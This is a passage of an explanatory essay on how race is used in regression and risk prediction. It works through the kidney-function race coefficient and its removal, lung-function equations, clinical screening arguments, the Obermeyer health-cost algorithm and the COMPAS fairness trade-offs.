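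The coding can also change the estimates themselves, because many modern procedures shrink uncertain coefficients towards zero. With white workers as the baseline, this pulls the estimate for Black workers towards the white figure, whereas the new coding pulls both towards the average. *Regression with race-modifiers* applies the method to the reading scores of 27,638 children in North Carolina.

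Changing the question can alter a result even more. The hiring studies held everything except race equal. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that experiments on decision-makers can instead let other traits differ as they do in society. In an invented example, prosecutors decide whether to charge people arrested in Brownsville, which is poor and largely Black, or on Manhattan's Upper East Side, which is rich and largely white.

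| Place of arrest | Share charged, whether Black or white | Share of Black arrests | Share of white arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownsville | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Upper East Side | 40% | 20% | 80% |

If the place is held equal, race has no effect. If the place varies with race, prosecutors charge 56 per cent of Black arrestees (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) and 44 per cent of white arrestees, a 12-point difference. Leavitt shows that both the zero and the 12-point difference can be causal effects on the prosecutor if researchers assign the case files at random.

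The choice also matters with real data. In Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters showed a preference for Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but no detectable preference when everything else was equal.

The 12-point figure suits Zuberi's purpose of describing stratification, since it includes the disadvantage Black defendants face because of where the police arrest them. But it doesn't show that prosecutors respond to race, because in this example they respond only to the neighbourhood. Researchers should report both figures, since a reader who saw only the 12-point figure could recommend retraining prosecutors to ignore race, which would achieve nothing here.

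The choice of race variable can also change conclusions. Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026), in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, compared how well several measures of race in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which also supplied the birth-weight data, accounted for wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline. The measure most earlier researchers had used was not the best for any of the five outcomes. No other measure was best for all of them, so Williams-Baron and Saperstein ask researchers to say which one they chose and why. Researchers who write "workers who classified themselves as Black" instead of "Black workers" show the reader which of several possible results they are reporting.

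### The quarrel over "white logic"

*White Logic, White Methods* makes much larger claims than the comment on birth weight. According to its summary, a white ideology has "poisoned almost all aspects of social science research", and only a "complete overhaul" of methods will be enough. The psychologist John Staddon writes in the James G. Martin Center's *The New Racism, Part II* that Bonilla-Silva's talk of "white methods" is unpleasantly reminiscent of the Nazi-era label "Jewish physics". He argues that scientific knowledge is universal, so there can be no white sociology. This is a good objection to anyone who would reject a regression because of who ran it.

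The psychologist Thomas Teo uses a similar label but gives it a more defensible meaning. In *What Is a White Epistemology in Psychological Science?*, Teo (2022) faults a narrow reliance on scientific method that leaves out history and context, a mistake that a researcher of any race could make. Zuberi and Bonilla-Silva did not reject every conventional method either, since they included Holland's chapter on causation.

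This reply preserves the criticism but weakens the case for the label "white". If the mistake is to ignore history, "ahistorical" describes it better, without encouraging readers to judge a method by who uses it. Defenders of the label could say that "white" identifies who benefited from the mistake. That may be true of Hoffman's work, but they would have to show it for each later study.

Staddon also complains that sociologists of this school say almost nothing about measurable causes. He would separate outside causes, such as discrimination, from differences in motivation, ability and family life. Zuberi's advice to measure what race stands for partly meets this complaint. But the two kinds of cause are hard to separate, and Staddon accepts that ability and motivation depend partly on family and education.

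Some of Zuberi's allies go further than he does and criticise standards that his own argument relies on. Arellano describes the usual ideas of rigour, validity and reliability as flawed. But a measure is valid if it measures what the researcher says it does, and Zuberi's main objection to the birth-weight study was that a mother's answer about her race is not a valid measure of her genes.

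## Medical risk formulas that include race

For more than two decades, American laboratories used a patient's race in place of a biological measurement when they estimated kidney function. If two patients of the same age and sex had identical blood tests, the one recorded as Black would get the healthier result. Doctors have used similar formulas to interpret breathing tests and to estimate the risk of heart disease, bone fractures and several cancers. Zuberi's criticism of the birth-weight study applies directly to a formula that treats race as a sign of a patient's biology, but it is less clear whether it applies to one that uses race only to make predictions more accurate.

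### How the kidney estimate acquired a race coefficient

The *glomerular filtration rate*, or GFR, is the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, for a body of standard size. It is about 100 in a healthy young adult, and a rate below 15 indicates kidney failure. Doctors can measure it directly by injecting a substance into the blood and tracking how quickly the kidneys remove it. This is slow, so laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly.

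The estimate comes from a regression: researchers measure people's filtration rate directly, then fit an equation that predicts it from creatinine and a few other facts. The first widely used equation, published in 1999, included whether the patient was African American. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that its developers justified this by writing that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". More muscle produces more creatinine, so on this theory a Black patient with a high creatinine level might have healthier kidneys than the level suggested.

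In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration replaced that equation with a more accurate one, known as CKD-EPI. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, from the US government's kidney institute, gives the formula in full. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

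where ^ means "to the power of". The 1.159 is a race coefficient in another form. The researchers predicted the logarithm of the filtration rate, and adding 0.148 to a logarithm multiplies the number itself by 1.159. In their data, Black participants did filter about 16 per cent faster, on average, than other people with the same creatinine, age and sex. But the equation contained no measure of muscle, so it could not show that muscle was the reason.

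The size of the race factor also depended on what else the researchers measured. It was 21 per cent in the older equation, 16 per cent in the 2009 one, and 8 per cent in a 2012 version that added a second substance, cystatin C. Adding cystatin C reduced the factor without any change in patients' kidneys, just as adding school funding to the wage study reduced the race coefficient without any change in pay. Cystatin C depends less on muscle than creatinine does, so the drop is consistent with something about creatinine differing between the groups. It does not show that the difference was inborn, because diet and illness also affect creatinine.

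The factor mattered most for transplants. An American with failing kidneys starts building up waiting time for a deceased donor's kidney when the estimate falls to 20, or when dialysis begins. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 without the factor would have qualified, but the factor raised it to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so the patient had to wait. If a patient's estimate without the factor falls by 3 a year, the factor delays qualification by about 11 months, because the adjusted estimate reaches 20 only when the unadjusted one has fallen to 17.3.

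### The 2021 equation

In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force on the use of race, and in 2021 it recommended a new equation without race. The equation came from Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New creatinine- And cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race*. They refitted the equation to Black and non-Black participants together, leaving race out, rather than just deleting the old equation's 1.159 multiplier for Black patients. They then compared the versions' estimates with directly measured filtration rates in other people.

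| Equation using creatinine | Typical error, Black participants | Typical error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2021 equation's median error is about as large as the old one's for Black patients, but in the opposite direction, and it is larger for everyone else. These medians cover people at all levels of kidney function. The errors should be smaller near an eGFR of 20, because both equations multiply their terms, so the error shrinks with the estimate.

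For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69, the old equation estimates kidney function at 20.9 if he is recorded as Black and 18.0 otherwise. The new equation gives 19.1 in both cases, so a Black man now qualifies for the waiting list and a white man still does. But for a white man of the same age with a level of 3.46, the estimate rises from 19.5 to 20.7, so he no longer qualifies until his kidneys get slightly worse.

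An estimate of kidney function that is too low leads to an earlier referral to a specialist, but it can also keep a patient from a useful drug. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) cites evidence that the race factor had helped more Black patients with diabetes get metformin, which doctors withhold when kidney function looks poor. Critics of removing the race factor also warned that hospitals might reject more Black kidney donors or give Black cancer patients smaller doses of chemotherapy.

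Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine avoids much of this trade-off. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both, without race, was more accurate than one using either alone and left smaller differences between Black and non-Black participants. This fits Zuberi's advice to measure whatever race was standing in for. Europe's federation of laboratory scientists also recommends wider use of cystatin C, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review about patients with diabetes. But for creatinine alone, the federation has kept the 2009 equation and reports no separate values for Black patients. If the American results hold in Europe, this version has the largest error for Black patients.

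### Giving back the waiting time

Changing the equation did not help Black patients who had already joined the waiting list late. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American list, banned race-based kidney estimates for its purposes on 27 July 2022. From 5 January 2023, it gave every transplant centre a year to search the records of its Black candidates for an earlier test that would have qualified them without the race factor. Suppose a Black woman's result was 22 in March 2018, and she joined the list two years later when it fell to 20, the qualifying level. Without the race factor, her 2018 result would have been 19, so the centre can ask the network to change her starting date to March 2018.

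By June 2025 the network had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 people, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026), a report on a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The median correction was 1.7 years, a large gain when the average wait is three to five years, and the corrections totalled 51,061 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of these people had received a kidney by the end of the study, though some would have received one without the correction.

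To estimate the policy's effect, Khazanchi and colleagues compared the trend in transplants before January 2023 with the trend afterwards.

| Candidates | Immediate change, per 1,000 listings | Later change, per 1,000 listings each month |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +5.3 | −0.10 |
| All others | +0.6 (could be chance) | −0.10 |

The comparison with other candidates makes the result more convincing, because most things that could have raised transplants in January 2023 would have raised them for everyone. Transplants then declined at the same pace in both groups, so Black candidates kept their relative gain.

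The doctor L. Ebony Boulware, who was not involved in the study, wrote that the results suggest the policy "did not harm individuals of other races". This is true of their overall transplant rate, but a kidney that goes to one patient cannot go to another. Transplants were increasing during these years, so the transplant rate for patients without a correction could stay the same even if they waited longer than they otherwise would have. The network can still defend moving them down the waiting list, because the old formula had put many of them ahead of people who were equally ill.

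Some of those who moved back were Black. Khazanchi was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, reports that a separate study by Jesse Schold found a similar figure, 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings, and large differences between transplant centres. Some patients did not qualify because they had no earlier test, having learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed.

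Other patients probably qualified but could not prove it. At a large transplant centre in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the network had identified as possibly eligible. Of these, 109 gained time, an average of 2.7 years and in one case 21 years. Another 104 gained none because the centre could not find the necessary laboratory results. The remaining 61 had already received a kidney, left the list or died. Schold suggests that patients with better access to health care were more likely to have old test results, so the remedy may have been least helpful to patients who had received the worst care.

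The remedy also required a race variable. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), a paper prepared for the network's board, explains that centres assess only candidates listed as Black or African American. A patient whose doctor had recorded her as Black when calculating her kidney function, but whose transplant centre later listed her as white, would get no correction. The paper proposed that each centre write down how it confirms a candidate's race, but did not require patients to check the entry themselves. A hospital that had deleted race from its records in 2021 could not have found the people its formula had delayed. This is a strong case for Zuberi's policy of keeping racial data to show what institutions have done to people.

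### Lung function and what counts as normal

A breathing test measures how much air a patient can blow out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with what they expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and for many years they also took race into account. The expected value was lower for Black patients, so the same result looked healthier if the patient was Black.

Suppose doctors expect a white man to blow out 4 litres of air and a Black man of the same height to blow out 3.5, and they treat anything below 80 per cent of the expected value as impaired. A result of 3 litres is 75 per cent for the white man and 86 per cent for the Black man, so only the white man counts as impaired. If doctors use a single expected value of 3.8 litres, both men are at 79 per cent and both count as impaired. But a white man who blows out 3.1 litres moves from 78 to 82 per cent and no longer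 counts as impaired.

In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group of lung specialists, published a single lung function equation for patients of all races. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that it is a weighted average of the older race-specific equations, so it is "race neutral" only in the sense that doctors no longer choose an equation by race. The American Thoracic Society recommended the equation in 2023. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that, under the new equation, 22.8 per cent of Black patients moved to a more severe category and 19.3 per cent of white patients moved to a less severe one.

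James Diao and colleagues estimated in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024) that the change could alter whether about 12.5 million people in the United States count as having impaired breathing. They estimated that one type of impairment would become 141 per cent more common among Black people and 69 per cent less common among white people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. Someone with a worse result can also lose a job that requires healthy lungs, or a surgeon may decide against operating on them, so Black patients would not gain in every way.

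Diao and colleagues found that the older race-specific equations and the newer race-neutral ones were about equally good at predicting symptoms, illness and death. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reviews other evidence supporting this finding, and adds that the older equations may have led doctors to underestimate lung disease in Black patients. It is therefore hard to defend the older equations on the grounds that they predict better. They used race to decide what was normal. If polluted air or poor housing had damaged the lungs of many Black people in the reference group, that damage lowered the value doctors expected of a healthy Black patient. Zuberi's objection applies fully here, because the formula treated a possible result of racial stratification as a property of Black bodies.

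### The case for predicting with race

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557, the part of the Affordable Care Act that bans discrimination in health care. From May 2025 the rule required hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find tools, including risk formulas, that use race as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The rule did not ban race as an input, so hospitals have to decide which uses are harmful. Some economists argue that removing race can itself harm patients.

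The economist Charles Manski gives the simplest form of the argument for including race. Manski (2021), *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, treats race as one more fact that may help a doctor predict disease. On this view, a doctor can predict how likely a patient is to fall ill without knowing what causes the illness. Nor does it matter whether race is biological or social, since a social classification can also be associated with disease. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) says that opponents "have not made clear the logic" of excluding race from predictions because it is a social construct.

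Zuberi's two arguments that race cannot be a cause do not count against a formula that only predicts. Patients recorded as Asian have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and weight, and a formula can use that difference to predict diabetes whatever the reason for it.

A hypothetical clinic shows how ignoring this can lead to bad advice. Screening a patient for diabetes costs $100, including the patient's time, and finding a case early is worth $5,000, so screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 2 per cent (100 / 5,000). The patients have similar weights and fall into two age groups. Within each age group, Asian patients have twice as high a risk as white patients.

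| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| White patients who have diabetes | 120 of 8,000 (1.5%) | 144 of 8,000 (1.8%) |
| Asian patients who have diabetes | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 2,000 (3.6%) |
| All patients who have diabetes | 180 of 10,000 (1.8%) | 216 of 10,000 (2.16%) |
| Advice from a score without race | Screen nobody | Screen everybody |
| Advice from a score with race | Screen Asian patients | Screen Asian patients |

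The score without race gives each patient the average risk for their age group. It is well *calibrated* for the clinic as a whole, meaning that among patients given a risk of 1.8 per cent, 1.8 per cent have diabetes. But it is too low for Asian patients and too high for white patients.

If the clinic adds race to the score, younger Asian patients gain the most. Screening all 2,000 of them costs $200,000 and finds 60 cases, which is worth $300,000, a gain of $50 a person. Older white patients gain $10 a person on average, because the clinic no longer spends $800,000 to find 144 cases when finding them is worth $720,000. But the 144 who have diabetes lose, because the clinic stops finding their disease early. Nothing changes for younger white patients or older Asian patients.

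Manski and colleagues prove that this kind of average gain can never be negative under their assumptions. For the clinic, let p be the risk in an age group as a whole and p_z the risk in each racial group within it. A patient who isn't screened counts as 0, so

average of max(0, 5,000p_z − 100) ≥ max(0, 5,000p − 100)

The left side is the value of making the best choice for each racial group separately, and the right side is the value of the best single choice for everyone. For the younger patients, the left side is $10 and the right side is 0. The proof works for any information about patients, not only race. The gain equals the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by their average benefit, which here is 20 per cent of $50, or $10.

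The assumptions Manski and colleagues make matter more than their algebra. They assume that doctors know the true risk in each group, that the records of who became ill are correct, and that one patient's treatment does not affect anyone else. The last assumption is false when patients compete for kidneys. Manski and colleagues also accept that a better measurement, such as cystatin C, can make race unnecessary.

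### How often race changes a decision

In real data, race can improve a prediction considerably and still change little for patients. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used a national health survey of about 18,000 American adults, and first predicted diabetes from age and weight for height alone. About 2 per cent of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1 per cent had diabetes, while slightly less than 1.5 per cent of white patients with a predicted risk of 2 per cent had it. Doctors usually recommend screening at a risk of about 1.5 per cent, so some Asian patients who needed screening scored too low to be recommended for it.

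Including race in the score largely corrected these errors, but most people received the same advice either way. Assuming screening costs $100, the average gain from including race was about $1.50 per person.

| Group | Same advice with or without race | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | nearly $8 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | about 5 cents |
| Black | 97% | about 4 cents |

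The gains are small because race changes the advice only for people near the cut-off, where the benefit and cost of screening are about equal. In the invented clinic, a white patient with a risk of 1.8 per cent loses only $10 from unnecessary screening, because that risk is close to the 2 per cent cut-off.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found the same pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. For each disease, at least 95 per cent of people received the same recommendation with or without race in the formula. For heart disease, the formula without race was worth 388 units per 10,000 people and using race added 2, where one unit is the benefit of treating one person who needs it, before subtracting costs. The researchers assumed that the existing formulas with race were accurate and measured the others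 against them, so the benefit of using race may be overstated if those formulas contain errors.

Including race in a risk score matters more when there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. If only people with a risk of heart disease above 12 per cent could receive statins, the gain for Black patients from including race would be about 80 units per 10,000. The score without race would wrongly exclude some Black patients whose risk is well above the point where treatment is worthwhile, so each mistake would deprive a patient of more benefit.

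Coots and colleagues give organ transplants as their example of such scarcity, yet Black patients gained when the network removed race from the kidney equation. This is consistent with their result, which concerns formulas that underestimate Black patients' risk when they leave out race. The old equation made Black patients look healthier by including race, and it was also inaccurate for them. Whether including race helps a group therefore depends on whether the coefficient raises or lowers the group's estimated risk and whether it is accurate.

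When including race in a formula brings only a small benefit, other considerations can reasonably outweigh it. Coots and colleagues give the example of patients' trust in medicine. A clinic might give up $1.50 a patient to keep that trust, but it should first find out whether its Asian patients, who would lose nearly $8 each on average, would make the same choice.

### Race as a correction for poor records

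A race coefficient can also compensate for information that doctors failed to collect. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Having a parent or sibling with the disease normally raises the risk. Black participants had higher rates of the cancer than white participants, but they were less likely to report such a relative (5.9 against 8.4 per cent) and more likely to say they did not know whether they had one. Some Black participants with no recorded family history probably did have an affected relative.

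Zink and colleagues built one score without race and another that let both the baseline risk and the weight given to family history vary by race. The table gives the odds of cancer for people with a recorded family history, relative to people of the same race without one.

| Participants | Score without race | Score with race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.26 times as high | 1.80 times as high |
| Black | 1.26 times as high | 1.02 times as high |

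The score without race gives "no family history" the same weight for everyone, although the family history record is useful for other participants and nearly useless for Black participants. It therefore underestimates Black participants' risk. Including race raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest scores from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. If doctors screened that half, they would screen more Black patients using the score that includes race.

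Part of this coefficient reflects how well clinics and families pass on medical information, and none of it need reflect anything about Black people's bodies. This is close to the interpretation Zuberi wants. The problem is also common. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found differences by race and language in the family histories of 522,105 patients at two American health systems.

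However, poor records may explain only part of the increase from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. Among people with no known family history, the odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for white ones, and Zink and colleagues think unequal screening, care and surroundings also contributed to this difference. Including race improved prediction only slightly, raising the score's ability to rank people by risk from 0.606 to 0.613 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking every patient carefully about their relatives could improve the records, though it wouldn't help people whose relatives never received a diagnosis.

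### Unstable categories and unlike people

The proof by Manski and colleagues holds even if race is measured imperfectly, as long as the doctor knows the risk associated with that measure. But a formula may be developed from a study in which people reported their own race, then used in a clinic where staff guess it. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, a study at a hospital serving many poor patients, race was sometimes the patient's own answer and sometimes the technician's inference. The race variable may then record something different in the clinic than in the study behind the formula, and the proof no longer guarantees a gain.

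The formula also has no intermediate factor for a patient with one Black parent, so the laboratory must either multiply by 1.159 or leave the result unchanged. The patient's result can therefore change by 16 per cent if a clerk ticks a different box. According to The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*, Manski accepts that racial categories miss such differences but still thinks that using them helps overall.

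Averaging over people with different risks is a problem even when everyone agrees on the categories. Suppose half of the 2,000 younger Asian patients in the invented clinic have a risk of 1 per cent and the other half have a risk of 5 per cent. The average is still 3 per cent, so a clinic using the score with race would screen all of them. The high-risk group gains $150 a person, but the low-risk group loses $50 a person to unnecessary tests. The clinic reports an average gain of $50 for "Asian patients", even though the low-risk group would be better off with the score without race.

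This is a good argument for finer categories or better measurements, but not for leaving race out. A score without race averages over an even more varied group, including white patients with half the risk. Someone who objects to treating Hmong and Japanese Americans alike has little reason to prefer a formula that treats both like white Americans.

### Measuring the causes instead

Opponents of using race in medical formulas also object that it keeps researchers from looking for what makes people ill. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, recommend replacing race, where it is used as a proxy for biology, with information about patients' social conditions and surroundings. This information can help doctors identify problems they can address, such as a patient being unable to afford healthy food, which a coefficient for being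 Black does not reveal.

Adding such information does not always make race unnecessary for prediction. Coots and colleagues tried a diabetes score that included waist size, family history, income, insurance and whether patients had enough to eat, and it was still miscalibrated by race. So a hospital cannot assume that a few social questions will replace race. It has to check, as Inker and colleagues did with cystatin C. The remaining difference in the diabetes score is not necessarily genetic, since the survey measured income at one time and did not cover everything in a person's history.

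Manski and his co-author John Mullahy regard the use of race as temporary, until researchers can measure things such as pollution directly. The danger is that nobody will pay for those measurements once the race coefficient predicts well enough. In estimates of kidney function, cystatin C was already available in 2012, but the race factor stayed in use until doctors and students objected on moral grounds.

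Better predictions can also fail to address the main problem. Coots and colleagues note that Black American women develop breast cancer less often than white women but die of it at a rate 40 per cent higher. A perfectly calibrated formula for predicting who gets the disease would assign Black women lower risks, and a hospital that relied on it alone might never examine what happens to them after diagnosis. Formulas can also be fitted to faulty records. If doctors miss more cases of a disease in Black patients, a race coefficient will wrongly lower those patients' predicted risk. Leaving out race doesn't prevent this kind of error, as a formula that used health costs to measure illness has shown.

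Manski and colleagues separate treating patients from preventing disease. In a second version of their model, society first decides whether to reduce people's risks, for example through support for poor families or laws against discrimination, and doctors later treat patients given the risks they still have. A doctor can then use race when treating patients while campaigning against its effects in society. Zuberi could accept much of this, since he also wants society to change and thinks racial data will be needed until it does.

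In the model, the formulas doctors use have no effect on what society decides to do. Jones, one of the critics interviewed by The EDU Ledger, rejects that assumption and argues that doctors who use race give people "a precedent" for thinking that race is real. If that belief weakens support for prevention, the harm could outweigh the benefit of a more accurate score. The experiments on prison figures and COVID-19 suggest that such an effect is possible but unreliable, and none of them tested a medical formula. Researchers could test this by giving patients the same advice with or without a statement that it took their race into account, then asking what they think causes the difference in risk.

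## Risk scores that leave race out

Risk scores outside medicine often leave race out. COMPAS draws on 137 variables, and race is not one of them, according to the AI Incident Database. Deleting race stops a program from applying a race coefficient, but other variables can have the same effect as that coefficient.

Suppose a lender wants to predict the wages of people like the eight invented workers. All four Black workers live in one postcode and all four white workers in another. If the lender replaces race with postcode, the regression gives

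wage = 20 − 3 × (first postcode) + 2 × (years of education)

and every prediction is the same as before. Real lenders have used American zip codes to deny Black applicants financial services, which Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) gives as a classic example of harm from a variable that correlates with race.

If the lender has neither race nor postcode, the result is

wage = 18.20 + 2.20 × (years of education)

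Each year of education is now associated with $2.20 more in pay instead of $2. The return to education hasn't changed, but workers with more education are more often white, so the education coefficient now includes part of the racial gap. A lender could drop education too, but almost everything else it might use, such as savings or job history, also differs by race.

If the outcome that a score predicts partly records how institutions have treated people, the score will reproduce that treatment even when none of its inputs correlates strongly with race.

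### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals offer some patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs it most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 per cent.

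At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and its predictions were well calibrated. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill they were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations for the difference in cost, including transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination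 by them.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new scores on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the outcome.

| Outcome the score predicts | Black share of the top 3 per cent | Share of all costs in the top 3 per cent | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
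| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients with the highest scores. The new score was better at finding sick patients, as the hospital wanted, but worse at finding expensive ones.

Obermeyer and colleagues also calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which no hospital knows when it calculates a score, so the table's 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a real score could achieve.

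Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The new version still excluded race as an input, although the researchers had needed the race variable to discover the error.

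A count of chronic conditions is a less distorted target than cost, but it still partly measures access to care. Patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so if Black patients have more trouble seeing one, the records will miss some of their illnesses.

### The conflict over COMPAS

Courts in Broward County used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated scores of 5 or more as higher risk and checked whether each defendant was arrested again within two years.

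| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk score, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

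ProPublica concluded that the errors were biased because, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant about the same for both groups, since 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants who received one had a new arrest. Other researchers confirmed that the score was roughly calibrated by race.

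Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that their standards conflict whenever the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people with the outcome. Four quantities are involved:

- p is the group's base rate.
- PPV is the share of people with a high-risk score who have a new arrest.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score rated low risk.
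- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score rated high risk.

For any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. An invented score shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
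| People rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| New arrests among those rated high risk | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| High-risk ratings among those with no new arrest | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The score rates 60 per cent of the people with a new arrest in each group as high-risk, and a high-risk rating is right 60 per cent of the time in each. Group A has more high-risk ratings, and so more mistaken ones, but fewer people without a new arrest, so its false positive rate is higher. A court could equalise the false positive rates by letting the score miss many more new arrests in Group A. Chouldechova calculated that doing this with COMPAS, while keeping high-risk ratings equally likely to be right in each group, would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 to around 70 per cent.

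A more sophisticated score can't escape the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They asked for calibration within each group, and for equal average scores across groups both among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. A little algebra shows why these requirements conflict. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it, the same in both groups. A calibrated score's average over a whole group equals that group's base rate, so

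px + (1 − p)y = p

This has to hold for both groups, which is possible only if their base rates are equal or if x = 1 and y = 0, which means predicting every case perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the result also applies to human decision-makers, so a judge who estimated risks without software would face the same conflict.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also mistakenly included too many people with new arrests in its data, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this changes how often a high-risk score is right, but barely changes the error rates ProPublica mainly complained about.

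Another of ProPublica's results is easy to misread, in the way Zuberi warns about, as an effect of race on risk scores. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history, the charge and later arrests, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score. COMPAS never receives a defendant's race, so the coefficient for race must reflect other information that the program uses and the regression left out or measured crudely. The regression doesn't identify that information.

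### What a base rate records

The theorems take the base rates as given. In the COMPAS data, these were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. The figures count new arrests, but a reader could easily mistake them for the rates at which the two groups commit crimes, which would be a new form of the error Zuberi criticises.

Police don't catch most offenders. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. So some of the defendants with no new arrest had probably committed another crime. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the arrest rates will differ even when the offending rates don't.

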